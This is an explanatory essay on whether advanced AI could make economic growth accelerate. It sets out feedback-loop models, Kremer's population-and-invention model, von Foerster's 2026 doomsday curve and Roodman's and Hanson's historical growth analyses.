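# Should growth be expected to accelerate? Why past technology has not already produced an explosion

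## The objection, the replies and the arithmetic of feedback

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists measure it for the whole world using gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced in a year. In the long run, output per person grows mostly because technology improves, and people use existing technology to invent new technology. Growth therefore contains a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own input.

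In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good applied the same idea to machines. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person "could design even better machines", which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers extended the idea to the whole economy. If AI systems could do research and production as well as people, and each generation of systems helped to build the next, growth might become many times faster than ever before. Others doubt this because technology has been helping people invent technology for centuries, and the world economy still grows by only about 3% a year.

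### Kinds of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate, which is about 70 years at 1% and about 23 years at 3%.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" suggests speed. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples of exponential growth, a bank account that earns 1% a year and computing capacity, which rose by about 60% a year for roughly half a century.

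Growth accelerates when the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is accelerating growth in which doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite number of years, so the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

Growth is explosive if it is fast enough, whether or not it is accelerating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold at growth of gross world product of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years and grow about fourteenfold in a decade. The closest a large economy has come is China's average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, when it was catching up with technology that other countries already used. An economy could in principle grow at a steady 30%, and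 growth could accelerate for thousands of years before reaching that rate.

### The objection

The historical case against an explosion is a short argument:

1. Technology already speeds up the invention of more technology.
2. Growth has not exploded.
3. So more capable technology, AI included, gives no special reason to expect an explosion.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, defended this position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. "We're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades," he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel. The industrial revolution automated physical work. Compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions, automated part of programming, and search engines and code editors already help engineers build the next AI model. Karpathy had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones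 in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output, and could not find it. "GDP is the same exponential," he said. He argued that each invention spreads so slowly that its effects average out into the existing trend. He expects AI to spread in the same way and growth to stay at about 2%.

Software is the most awkward case for the view that growth will accelerate. Programmers have automated cognitive work for about seventy years, more of it each decade, yet growth rates have if anything fallen over the past half-century. Anyone who forecasts that software will greatly raise growth needs to explain why it has not done so yet.

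The strong version of the objection is that an explosion is impossible. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued this in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarises Chollet's argument that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, including its tools and culture, rather than in individual brains, and that civilisation has long been improving itself. On this account, self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so they "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" and their improvement tends to be linear or S-shaped.

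That is too strong as a claim about output. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, which is exponential growth, and Chollet himself describes the civilisation that produced it as a self-improving system. He may have had scientific progress in mind, which is harder to measure. The claim is also softer in the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, which says that recursive self-improvement is real but "typically" produces no explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how fast the new bottleneck can itself improve, or why the rate should be 3% a year.

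People who hold the modest version of the objection accept that an explosion is possible, but they treat steady growth as the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts something else. Karpathy holds roughly this view and told Patel he was "pretty willing to be convinced". Most economists seem to hold it too. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson found most useful, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers showed respondents growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, and did not ask about advanced AI.

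Who bears the burden of proof depends on which period of history we take as the default. Output per person in frontier economies, those already using the best available technology, has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth rate of gross world product has risen over 10,000 years. Davidson would give the recent record more weight for near-term forecasts, because the data are better, and the long record increasing weight for forecasts further into the future. Davidson also argues that anyone who wants to *rule out* explosive growth bears a burden of proof too, since they must reject every theory on which it is plausible. This argument counts against Chollet, but it has little force against someone who only expects steady growth until there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

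### Two replies

Some people reply that growth did accelerate and that the steady period is the exception. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Christiano considers the objection that technology already speeds up technological progress, so the acceleration should be visible by now. Christiano writes that this "seems like a weak objection" because growth has been accelerating "except for a historically brief period of 50–75 years". By the essay's figures, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double around 10,000 years ago and about 15 years in the twentieth century. Christiano does not think extending this trend gives a robust prediction, and accepts that slow growth may well continue. The essay concludes only that much faster growth should not be a surprise.

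Others answer that earlier technology automated only some tasks, so the supply of people to do the rest continued to limit output. In Davidson's example, machines make the bread and cheese for sandwiches very quickly, but a person still has to put them together, so production is limited by how fast that person works. Machinery is an accumulable input, meaning that a society can increase it by investing its output. Human labour mostly is not, because richer societies have had fewer children per family since about 1880. AI that could do everything a worker does would remove the last human step, and investment could then buy labour as well as machinery. Patel pressed this point with Karpathy, saying that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task a person can) differs from earlier inventions "because it's labor itself".

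The historical reply works well against sweeping claims. Felten wrote in the CITP post that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially, and Christiano answered in the comments that the growth rate of the human population had once been 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The reply is weaker against the modest version of the objection. The brief period that Christiano sets aside is the most relevant precedent for AI because it is the one with computers, and it has grown by a dozen years since 2014. Without knowing why acceleration stopped, we can't say whether the pause is more likely to end soon or never end. The labour bottleneck is one possible cause.

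Karpathy also had an answer on labour. He pointed out that computing was labour too, and that growth went on as before when machines took over information processing and whole occupations disappeared. He expects AI to do some things well, fail at others and work its way gradually into the economy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, objects that this partly denies the premise of AGI instead of showing that AGI would leave growth unchanged. The objection seems fair, but it is reasonable to doubt the premise. Davidson grants that AI which continued the past pace of automation would give no particular reason to expect explosive growth. So the two sides may agree about what would follow if machines replaced workers completely, but they disagree about how complete and how sudden the replacement will be.

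### How strong a loop has to be

Both replies take for granted that a feedback loop can be stronger or weaker. One equation makes this exact:

dy/dt = a · y^(1+b)

Here y is the quantity whose growth depends on its own size, such as world output, and dy/dt is its gain per year. The constant a sets the starting speed, and the exponent b is the loop strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same equation to the capability of AI systems, with a single letter in place of 1+b.

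Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a · y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate stays at a however large the economy becomes. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as y grows, and if b is negative, it falls. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^b.

Suppose growth starts at 3% a year. With b = 0, output keeps doubling every 23 years. With b = 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 41% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. With b = −0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before.

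| Loop strength b | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth rate after four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 28 years | 39 years | 55 years | 78 years | 0.75% |
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 14 years | 10 years | 7 years | 12% |

The doubling times in the bottom row form a shrinking geometric series, so their sum is finite. The time needed per unit gain in y is 1/(a · y^(1+b)). Adding up this time from the starting level to infinity gives 1 divided by the product of b and the starting growth rate. For b = 0.5 and 3% growth, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Growth on this curve passes the explosive threshold of 30% after 60 years, when output is 100 times its starting level, and output goes to infinity in the remaining seven years.

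The date is very sensitive to b. Growth that starts at 3% takes 30/b years to reach 30%, which is 30 years if b is 1, 60 if it is 0.5, and 300 if it is 0.1. An economy can therefore be on a hyperbolic path without anything remarkable happening within a human lifetime. In his essay, Christiano gives what he calls the stereotyped story about AI, which corresponds to b = 1. In this story, a year of work halves the cost of AI research, the next halving takes six months, the one after that takes three, and within a year of the first halving the rate of progress is infinite. Christiano thought reality was very unlikely to be so simple, but he found the basic conclusion plausible.

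A feedback loop alone does not imply acceleration. All three rows of the table describe feedback, since in each a larger economy adds more output per year than a smaller one. At b = −0.5, the yearly gain rises less than in proportion to the economy's size. Feedback disappears only at b = −1, where the yearly gain is the same at every size and growth is linear. That technology helps people invent technology therefore shows that b is above −1, but acceleration requires b above zero. This weakens any argument that infers an explosion from the existence of a loop alone. It also weakens the objection, because the loop may have been too weak to produce an explosion so far, and a change in how it works could make it stronger.

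That change can be written down. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that economists still use:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 or less because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the loop strength is −β, so growth slows. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A stands for how efficiently those systems run, research labour rises in proportion to A. This adds λ to the exponent, so the loop strength becomes λ − β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this derivation to show that even a model built around diminishing returns can yield a hyperbola. With made-up values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for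 β, switching from human to AI researchers would raise the loop strength from −0.5 to 0.3, even though ideas would be no easier to find. If β were larger than λ, the switch would help, but growth would still slow.

Jones's equation also explains why steady growth need not mean that b is zero. On his account, technology has advanced exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially. The growing number of researchers made up for a feedback loop too weak to sustain growth by itself.

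Short records make b hard to estimate. After 20 years, the three economies in the table have grown to 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 times their starting size, and wars, recessions and measurement errors could hide much of the difference. It is better to measure a record's length in doublings of output than in years. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* did this to challenge the historical reply, noting that since 1955 world output had doubled four times while its growth rate had fallen by almost half. Four doublings at b = 0.5 would have raised the rate fourfold, whereas a fall by half implies a b of about −0.25. So a pause that looks short in years looks rather long when measured in doublings. But the estimate of b depends heavily on the starting point, and the commenter began from a growth rate of nearly 6%. In the data that Davidson cites, growth first passed 3% shortly after 1900 and averaged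 about 3.5% over the two decades before 2021, which would put b close to zero for the whole period.

### Why no curve reaches infinity

Accelerating growth does not have to be hyperbolic. Suppose that each doubling of output adds one percentage point to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Growth goes from 3% to 4%, 5% and 6%, and successive doublings take roughly 23, 17, 14 and 12 years. The growth rate rises without limit, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so output stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the equation with a fixed b excludes this case, because any b above zero produces a hyperbola. An infinite endpoint therefore seems inevitable partly because of the choice of formula.

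No real quantity becomes infinite, and the people who use these models do not expect one to. An economy following the b = 0.5 curve would need to complete its tenth doubling in about ten months and its eleventh in about seven. All the factories, mines and power stations behind each doubling would have to be built in that time. Each pass through the feedback loop would also have to keep getting shorter, approaching zero time. Once it can get no shorter, the economy must fall below the hyperbola. Limits on materials, energy or technology itself might cause this sooner.

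A hyperbola can therefore describe only a limited period of history. The same is true of an exponential, which often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola may still fit its period better than any equally simple curve, and even a short period can include an enormous rise in output. Its impossible endpoint is a poor reason to dismiss the model, though a good fit doesn't justify trusting it up to a particular date. In the exchange with Felten, Christiano conceded that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely. He asked whether technology has already reached its limits or whether growth of 10% or 100% a year is still possible.

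## Population and invention before 1960: a feedback loop that did accelerate

For most of history, better technology mainly produced more people. A new crop or a better plough let a piece of land yield more food, and the extra food kept more children alive. Some of those children grew up to invent things themselves, so a larger population had more ideas, which allowed it to grow again.

The growth rate of world population certainly rose, from about 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BC to about 2% a year in the 1960s. It is harder to establish whether the feedback loop between population and invention caused the rise.

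### From ideas to food to people

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a short model. He begins with production on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, which for most of history was largely food. A is the level of technology, p is the population and T is land. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. Since the supply of land does not change, Kremer sets T to 1, and output per person is then A · p^(α−1). Because α−1 is negative, adding people lowers output per person. If α is 2/3, doubling the population with no new technology raises output by only 59%, and each person has about a fifth less than before.

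The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. People multiply when income per person is above some level s, and their numbers fall when it is below. This level need not mean bare survival, because customs about marriage and children also affect it. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income is always at s and technology alone determines how many people there are:

p = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

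If α is 2/3, the outer exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this step by comparing countries whose land and technology differed before industrialisation. They found that the more productive countries had denser populations but not noticeably richer ones.

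Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use an idea at once, whereas two people cannot eat the same loaf, so a larger population does not have to divide its inventions into smaller shares. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population:

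(dA/dt)/A = g · p

Here g is research productivity per person. By the Malthusian equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] · p

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the loop strength b is 1. A population that starts growing this way at 1% a year doubles in 50 years, doubles again in the next 25, and reaches infinity 100 years after the start.

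The assumption about invention looks too generous, since ideas may get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer therefore also tries Jones's research equation, with the whole population as the researchers. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to p^λ / A^β. Because A rises in step with p^(1−α), the loop strength becomes

b = λ − β(1−α)

Kremer considers an extreme case in which λ and β are both 1. Each inventor then adds a fixed amount to technology, and earlier inventions don't help later inventors. With a constant number of inventors, technology would grow only linearly. But with α at 2/3, the loop strength for the population is 2/3, and growth is still hyperbolic. Each small gain in technology supports many more people, so the number of inventors rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The loop can therefore accelerate just by adding inventors, even if tools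 don't make each one more productive.

### A million years of population figures

To test the model, Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BC onwards. The oldest estimates are based on archaeology, later ones are based partly on Roman and Chinese censuses, and most of those after 1920 come from United Nations figures. The table below shows a selection, with an added column for the growth rate divided by the population. If the model were exact, every number in that column would be the same.

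| Year | Population (millions) | Growth rate over the following period | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |

From the first row to the last, the growth rate rises almost 7,000-fold, while the ratio in the last column varies by a factor of about seven. The model fits well for one so crude, although these rows skip the periods it fits worst. World population was no larger in 1400 than in 1200 because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

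Kremer then ran a regression on 37 periods, fitting the straight line that best predicts the growth rate from the population at the start of each period. If technology had advanced at a steady pace regardless of population, the line would be flat. Instead, each additional billion people went with an extra 0.52 percentage points of yearly growth, with a standard error of 0.026, which makes a true slope of zero very unlikely. The line also passed almost exactly through the origin, as it should under the model, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

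The slope barely changed when Kremer dropped everything before 200 BC. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. He also estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it at 1, which amounts to estimating b directly. The results ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the years included and how he weighted them. Kremer advised treating these estimates with caution because quite different values fit almost equally well, but all the estimates are far above zero.

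The 92% figure overstates how well the model fits, because nearly all the variation comes from the past two centuries, when both population and growth were high. A line that passes near those points will fit the data well overall, whatever happened earlier. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share of variation explained fell to 62%. In the unweighted data, the relationship also loses statistical significance for several centuries after the decline of Rome began, and again after the Black Death.

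Population growth was accelerating even before the industrial era. By Kremer's figures, it averaged below 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, about 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide this pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast. This makes small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what the model predicts. Systematic errors could distort the pattern more, and scholars dispute the ancient figures.

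A correlation over time also cannot easily show what caused what. Technology might have accelerated for reasons unrelated to the number of people, with population simply following. Kremer replies that if population had no effect on technology, a doubling of technology would have to raise its own growth rate about eightfold to reproduce the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that. This rules out a single fixed law of self-accelerating technology, though Kremer concedes that such a law could have held for thousands of years and then changed. He finds that less plausible than a model in which people do the inventing.

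### Regions cut off by the sea

Better evidence would come from comparing isolated populations that began with similar technology but differed in size. The end of the last ice age created something close to this. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas, which covered the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The people of each region then had almost no contact with the others until about 1500.

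If hunter-gatherers lived at similar densities everywhere, the larger regions started with more people. On Kremer's model they should have invented more and ended up with denser populations. He compared their land areas with their populations around 1500:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
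| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead in 1500, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of the mainland, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which Kremer puts at about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out roughly 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island.

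Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds assume that every order was otherwise equally likely, which is doubtful. A larger landmass has a wider range of climates, plants and animals as well as more people. The Old World had most of the large animals that people have domesticated, and over half of Australia is desert. Any advantage that comes with area could produce the same ranking, even if the number of inventors made no difference.

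The regions' starting conditions were not equal either. The sea separated them at different dates, and Kremer counts sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World although there was little contact across the Sahara. Flinders Island is weak evidence because a tiny population can die out through bad luck, whatever its technology. Five regions are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

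Kremer also tested whether the model could reproduce the densities themselves, with less success. He chose the strength of the loop so that the Old World would reach its actual density by 1500, which required a loop more than six times as strong as the one in his regression. The model then correctly implied almost no increase in Australia and Tasmania, but it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate. The regional comparison therefore supports the claim that larger populations made faster progress, but provides little evidence of how much faster.

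### The equation that reached infinity in 2026

Thirty-three years before Kremer's paper, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted the same kind of curve in the journal *Science*. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their starting point was communication rather than invention. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can cooperate, the three argued, and a larger group might cope better with its environment than a smaller one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, and chose the numbers in their equation to fit 24 historical estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

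N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite. The fit put that date at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and the three settled on Friday 13 November. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End On November 13, 2026*, 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the date was supposedly a joke. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to a loop strength of about 1.01, almost the same as in Kremer's simple model.

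For mid-1960, τ is 2026.87 − 1960.5, or 66.37 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives a population of 2.81 billion. The equation also implies a growth rate of 0.99/τ, or 1.5% a year at that date. The table repeats the calculation for 2000 and 2020. The 1960 count is the United Nations figure Kremer used, and the later counts are the UN's 2024 estimates, as reproduced in *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024).

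| Middle of | Years left (τ) | Population by the equation | UN count | Growth rate by the equation | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.37 | 2.81 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% (average for the 1960s) |
| 2000 | 26.37 | 7.01 billion | 6.17 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 6.37 | 28.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 15.5% | 1.0% |

The equation was 7% too low in 1960, 14% too high in 2000, and more than three and a half times too high in 2020. It gives no finite number for 13 November 2026. The UN projects 8.30 billion people in 2026 and growth of 0.83% a year, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). The US Census Bureau's estimate for July 2026 is slightly lower, at 8.2 billion, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). At 0.83% a year the population would double in 84 years, but the UN projects that it will peak at 10.3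 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

The forecast seemed successful long after the acceleration had ended. The population growth rate peaked in 1963, only three years after the *Science* paper, as Ortiz-Ospina notes in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), while the equation required it to keep rising. But growth in the 1960s had been faster than the equation implied, so the population itself stayed ahead of the curve for another thirty years. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below the curve in about 1993. Checking the growth rate instead of the number of people would have shown the problem much earlier.

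### What the failure refutes

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. He was arguing for population control, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he used the equation to get attention. The *Science* paper proposed reducing births to just over two children per family. Kremer also thought the date was probably a joke. The three researchers still defended the extrapolation as modest, because they had almost two thousand years of data and were extending it by fewer than seventy years, or only 4%.

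The population had doubled only four or five times over the whole period studied, but the equation extrapolated to infinitely many more doublings in the years that remained.

The curve would have failed even if families had stayed large. By 1996 it required world population to grow by more than 3.24% a year. That is the 2026 rate in Somalia, one of the fastest-growing countries, according to Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). By 2020 it required 15.5%, far beyond what human biology allows. Food production and invention might in principle keep speeding up, but children take years to grow up. The equation also fails for the distant past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, reasonably close to the estimate of 125,000 that Kremer used, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

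The failed forecast shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data closely and still be wrong about the next seventy. It doesn't change how well the curve fits the earlier data, and a constant growth rate explains the population figures for 1500 or 1900 no better now than it did in 1960.

The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s does not refute the feedback loop that Kremer proposed, because population does not grow to infinity in his full model. That model drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately to technology. Technology eventually advances faster than people can multiply, so income per person begins to rise, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children. Population growth then falls while technology continues to improve. The model deserves only limited credit for predicting the slowdown, since Kremer built it in 1993, thirty years after the slowdown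 began. But it shows that one mechanism can produce both the long acceleration and its end.

The population record is therefore evidence that feedback between technology and growth can produce acceleration, and probably did for thousands of years, with a loop strength near 1. It is weaker evidence that acceleration will resume by itself, because the loop worked by turning extra output into extra people, and richer societies stopped doing that.

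## The industrial revolution: one long acceleration or a single jump?

The world economy now doubles about every 23 years, but before 1500 a doubling took well over a thousand years. Most of this speedup came in the centuries around the industrial revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain, when machines and coal took over work that people, animals, wind and water had done. Researchers disagree about whether those centuries continued an acceleration already thousands of years old or ended a long era of slow growth with no clear trend.

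The two histories suggest different causes. A feedback loop of constant strength, like Kremer's loop between population and invention, would speed growth up gradually over the whole period. If growth was flat for ten thousand years and then jumped, something other than a shortage of inventors probably held it back. We could then infer much less from the loop about whether growth will speed up again.

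### A single accelerating curve

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a simple version of the case for gradual acceleration. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, used economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output and found that each time the economy doubled, its yearly gain rose by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or roughly 2.8 to 3.4. Under exponential growth, the factor would be 2. In the equation dy/dt = a · y^(1+b), doubling y multiplies the yearly gain by 2^(1+b), so b lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

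If b is 0.5, an economy that starts out growing by 1% a year would reach infinite output in 200 years. When AI Impacts started the extrapolation at dates between 1300 and 1950, the curve reached infinity in the late twentieth century. Actual growth fell far behind the curve before then.

The pattern looks very regular on a suitable graph. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post named after the year the trend broke, plots the economy's doubling time at each date and finds "a near-perfect straight line" pointing to the early twenty-first century. The graph's logarithmic time axis gives the last few centuries as much room as the thousands of years before them. Such graphs show thousandfold changes clearly, but they make it hard to see errors of a factor of two, which turn out to matter here.

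An ordinary graph misleads in the opposite direction, by making a hyperbola seem to have a sudden break. The curve looks flat for most of its length and then almost vertical, even though one equation produces all of it. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, argues from this that the record does not show stagnation followed by an explosion. The shape that most people associate with the industrial revolution is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a jump.

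### Roodman's model

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added them to the equation as random shocks:

dY = (s · Y^(1+b) + δ · Y) · dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+b)) · dW

Y is gross world product. The term with s is the feedback loop, in which people invest part of their output in things that raise later output, such as machinery and research. The term with δ, which is negative, represents the decay of what they have built up. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock has lasting effects because it changes Y, and all later growth depends on Y. For example, if nobody had invented the wheel for another thousand years, the economy's whole later path would have been lower.

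Roodman's preferred fit of the model uses estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950, and gives a b of 0.55 (standard error 0.05). Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC differ widely, and the real record mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations that start from the economy of 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

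Roodman does not take the infinity literally. He notes that a growing economy could destroy resources it depends on, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The date itself is fragile. When Roodman added rougher estimates going back to one million BC, the median moved to 2041, and when he also used yearly data after 1950 it moved to 2060. With the preferred data cut off in 2000, the median was 2031. Nineteen more years of data thus pushed the date back by sixteen. (The paper appeared online again in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.)

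On a smooth hyperbola with b at 0.55, an economy 28 years from infinity would have grown by about 6.5% in 2019, roughly double the actual rate. Starting from actual growth of 3%, the same b would put infinity around 2080. The dates differ because expected growth in the model depends on how large the economy is, not on how fast it has been growing. Decades of slow growth slightly affect the estimate of b, but the model otherwise treats them as bad luck that isn't expected to continue.

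Roodman tested whether the model's prediction errors were random. If the shocks were independent, observations would fall above and below the model's predictions in no particular order. Instead, the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were progressively higher within the predicted range, and those since 1960 progressively lower. This suggests that the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown had causes that lasted longer than a single shock. The evidence for a break around 1800 is not overwhelming, though, because even a version of the model fitted only to data up to 1700 gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as in 1820.

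One reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's summary for a general audience, objected that the explosion follows almost automatically from the choice of growth law. This is partly right, since any b above zero produces one, but Roodman estimated b and could have found it to be zero or negative. He also tested a model with the same constant growth rate throughout history and clearly rejected it. However, hardly anyone defends that model. People who doubt the long acceleration usually believe that growth was slow and roughly steady, then rose to a higher rate.

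### Steady phases

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson developed a version of that view in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which describes two million years of history as a few phases, each with its own constant growth rate. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports the doubling times he collated: about 900 years for the period after farming spread, and about 15 years for the period since the Second World War. Growth among foragers was far slower. By the estimates Roodman uses, world output rose from $50 million a year in one million BC to $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, doubling five times, or about once every 200,000 years.

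Hanson added the phases together instead of switching from one to the next, so the transitions are gradual. If industry makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 3% a year while the rest does not grow, the whole economy grows by 0.03% a year. After 78 years, industry is ten times larger and the economy grows by nearly 0.3% a year. After 156 years, industry is half the economy, which now grows by 1.5% a year. The total growth rate has risen fiftyfold, although neither part of the economy has accelerated. World growth can therefore accelerate for a century or two even if every part of the world economy grows at a steady rate.

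Hanson also asked what a further phase would look like. By the figures above, farming economies grew about 220 times as fast as foraging ones, and the modern economy grows about 60 times as fast as farming ones. If another transition sped growth up by one of these ratios, the economy would double every 25 days to three months. Hanson's own calculation, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, gave "roughly two weeks or less", with the transition possibly coming within a century. He added that even a phase with two-year doublings would end after forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

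This extrapolation is based on only two transitions and includes no theory of why new phases begin. Roodman pointed out in a later discussion that adding the phases together, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, already existed among our ancestors two million years ago and have been growing at fixed rates ever since.

On a third account, the industrial revolution was a single jump from a low growth rate to a high one, rather than one in a sequence of jumps, and nothing in the record implies that the rate will change again. Growth could even fall back if the revolution came from a finite set of major inventions, most of which people have now made.

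### How the early figures were made

Choosing between these accounts requires estimates of output from long before anyone measured it. Up to 1500, those estimates are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income per person.

Historians have tended to copy or adjust one another's population figures. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate if the estimates share their sources. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. HYDE, a database for climate modelling, gives uncertainties of ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900.

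Estimates for foragers are worse. Hanson preferred a figure from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, half a million people for the period between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman multiplied the land area in Weiss's paper by its population density and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

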